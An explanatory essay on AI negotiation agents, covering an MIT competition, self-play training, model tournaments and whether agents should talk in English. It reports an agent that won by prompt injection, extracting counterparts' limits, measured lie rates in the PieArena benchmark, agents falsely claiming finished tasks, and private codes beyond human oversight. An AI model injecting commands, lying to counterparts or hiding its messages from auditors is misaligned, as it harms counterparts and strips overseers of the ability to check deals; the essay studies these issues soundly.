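GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and competitiveness. Warm agents reached agreement more often. This gave them more points on average in the negotiations with several terms. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that in completed deals, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents earned more in completed deals, and the two sides' combined gains were smaller.

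Facebook's bots showed a similar trade-off in 2017, when people walked away from the most stubborn one. Software counterparts also responded to warmth, but the evidence is correlational, and people who write warm instructions may be better negotiators in other ways.

The agent with the best overall results spent most of its effort on preparation. It had instructions to work out its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining, and to keep that analysis hidden. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for how its counterparts felt afterwards.

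The agent that claimed the most value relied on prompt injection, hiding commands in a message so that another language model obeys them. Its counterparts revealed the offers they were prepared to make, and it then pressed them whenever they proposed anything worse. The counterparts rated it in the bottom 4 percent. The tactic is degenerate because a human counterpart wouldn't obey such commands. Language models could still discover it by self-play, because a copy of the agent is likely to have the same vulnerability.

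People also negotiated with the agents in the competition, and by the time of the 2025 paper, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations. People's ratings of the agents had a correlation of 0.54 with the ratings from other agents, and Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that their findings about warmth probably extend to people. That seems fair for first impressions, though this correlation means that one set of ratings accounts for only about 29 percent of the variation in the other. The researchers couldn't yet rank the agents by their results against people, because they wanted at least 100 negotiations per agent and had fewer than ten, if the negotiations were spread evenly.

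These people were playing for prizes and had no contract to carry out afterwards. When the study appeared in the journal *PNAS* in June 2026, MIT Sloan (2026) noted that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals at scale. Those deals have real consequences, but knowing which companies use agents doesn't tell us how well the agents negotiate. A company could test that in a field trial by randomly assigning similar suppliers to an agent or a human buyer and following their contracts through to renewal.

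### Can self-play replace human negotiation data?

The best argument for self-play is that many negotiating mistakes are easy to check for. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), describes an agent whose client hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent agreed to pay $900, apparently because that was less than the usual $1,000. A training program can penalise this mistake in every practice game using only the budget and the final price, without any human dialogue.

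Practice might also help agents use what they know. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues had agents negotiate over several terms and told them what the other side wanted. The agents described those preferences accurately and early in their written reasoning, but the information didn't reliably improve their deals. They offered things the other side valued and often failed to ask for something they valued in return. Opening offers shaped the final agreements more than either side's preferences did. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in exchange for a concession made individual turns look more strategic, but it didn't make the final agreements more efficient.

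In principle, self-play is well suited to teaching agents to tell a profitable exchange from one that merely sounds clever, because the game's designer knows both sides' values and can set the reward accordingly. An agent could practise millions of exchanges with invented preferences, whereas the largest public collection of human negotiations contains only a few thousand conversations.

Real counterparts are harder to negotiate with than a copy of the agent, because a copy shares its habits. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and Qwen models on supply-chain deals in which the sides had private information. Gemini tended to open with aggressive offers. A second Gemini cancelled them out by doing the same, but GPT and Qwen made softer counteroffers, so the aggressive openings were decisive against them. Qwen was soft when it sold, which hurt it little against an equally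 soft copy but much more against other models. All 1,440 negotiations between different models ended in agreement, so the agreement rate didn't reveal these differences.

Games between copies of a model can't show which model bargains better, because a model's share of the gains against its copy, averaged over both roles, is always 50 percent, however well it bargains. When GPT-5.2 bought from a copy of itself, for example, the buyer got 37.9 percent of the gains and the seller got 62.1 percent.

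In self-play, the agent's opponent is also exactly as capable as the agent, because it is a copy. In the research that Stanford HAI describes, weaker seller agents made up to 14 percent less profit than in negotiations between equals. A small supplier may well have a weaker agent than the large company it sells to, and self-play gives that agent no practice against a stronger opponent.

A much-publicised tournament shows how far simulation can go in comparing models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), published on 5 December, reported on an analysis that Yale University had promoted without naming the five models or the winner. The primary paper is very probably the one by Bergemann and colleagues, because Dirk Bergemann is a Yale economist and the paper has the same numbers of models and negotiations.

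In that tournament, each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 25 pairings with an average of 600 negotiations each. The five models were o3, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. All were released in 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of December 2026. The negotiations also covered only price.

Simulated partners also don't hold grudges unless someone designs them to. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark on which leading models negotiated at the level of business-school students, checked transcripts for lies as well as scoring the deals. It measured lie rates of 39.9 percent for Gemini-3-Pro, 33.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and 31.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while xAI's models had rates roughly in the single digits or low teens. A reward based only on the value of the deal would make a model more likely to repeat a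 successful lie. In self-play, the deceived copy starts the next game with no memory of the lie, but a real supplier may remember it for years.

Self-play could probably replace much of the human data used to teach agents to do the sums and keep to their limits. But agents can't learn from self-play what clients want or how suppliers react when pushed too far. It would be sensible to use scarce human data to improve the simulation, with interviews to set realistic values and records of real refusals to train the practice partners. The agents could then practise as much as needed, although any errors in the interviews or records would carry over into what they learned.

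### Does English still matter when both sides are AI agents?

A private code shuts people out, but two agents trading with each other may have no human reader. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that English is a poor medium for them. A language model represents a situation internally as a large set of numbers, and a sentence can carry only part of it. If $h$ is the sender's internal state and $f$ turns it into words, the receiver has to guess the state from the words:

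$$\hat h=f^{-1}(f(h))$$

Many states can produce the same sentence, so here $f^{-1}$ is only an approximation and the guess $\hat h$ will almost always differ from $h$. Zhou and colleagues argue that these errors build up over a long exchange. They add that English is wordy and that agents sometimes say they have finished a task when they haven't. They want researchers to consider models built from the start to exchange structured information. Sullivan and Koller (2026) give this side some theoretical support by proving that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

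The argument works best for agents on the same team. A bargainer has good reason not to share its whole internal state, which may include the worst price it would accept. The prompt-injection agent in the MIT competition did well because it got other agents to reveal such information. The formula also shows that a sentence loses information, but not that the lost information was needed. A supplier that reads "$1.92 a box" doesn't need to know everything the buyer's model computed before writing it.

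The case for readable language is that the deals affect people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that agents are beginning to transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that people will never see most exchanges between agents, and asks whether someone harmed by the outcome will be able to reach anyone with the authority to fix it.

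English is useful even if nobody reads the messages as they are sent, because an auditor can read a small sample later and a client can go back to the record when a deal goes wrong. Software can check the rest, provided the words have kept their normal meanings. *PieArena* could measure lying only because its transcripts were intelligible. If the agents used a private code, an investigator would have to work out what each message meant before checking whether it was true. Zhou and colleagues accept that natural language makes agents easier to supervise and debug.

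Readable messages are not enough to protect a client, though. Employees could see two of the four markets in *Project Deal* on the office messaging system, including one with both models, but people with the weaker agent still didn't notice that they were doing worse. Anthropic found the disadvantage by comparing sales of the same items across markets. Someone who read only Haiku's sale of the bike would have seen an ordinary conversation that ended at $38. An auditor therefore needs comparable prices and the client's instructions as well as the transcript.

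Efficient messages can also be readable. Zhou and colleagues point to older languages for software agents, such as KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), in which each type of message has a defined meaning and expected effect. Dialogue acts such as counter(price=1.92) are also short, and they stay readable as long as training can't change what they mean. Agents could use them for price and quantity and use English for anything these acts don't cover, such as a supplier's request to deliver once a week.
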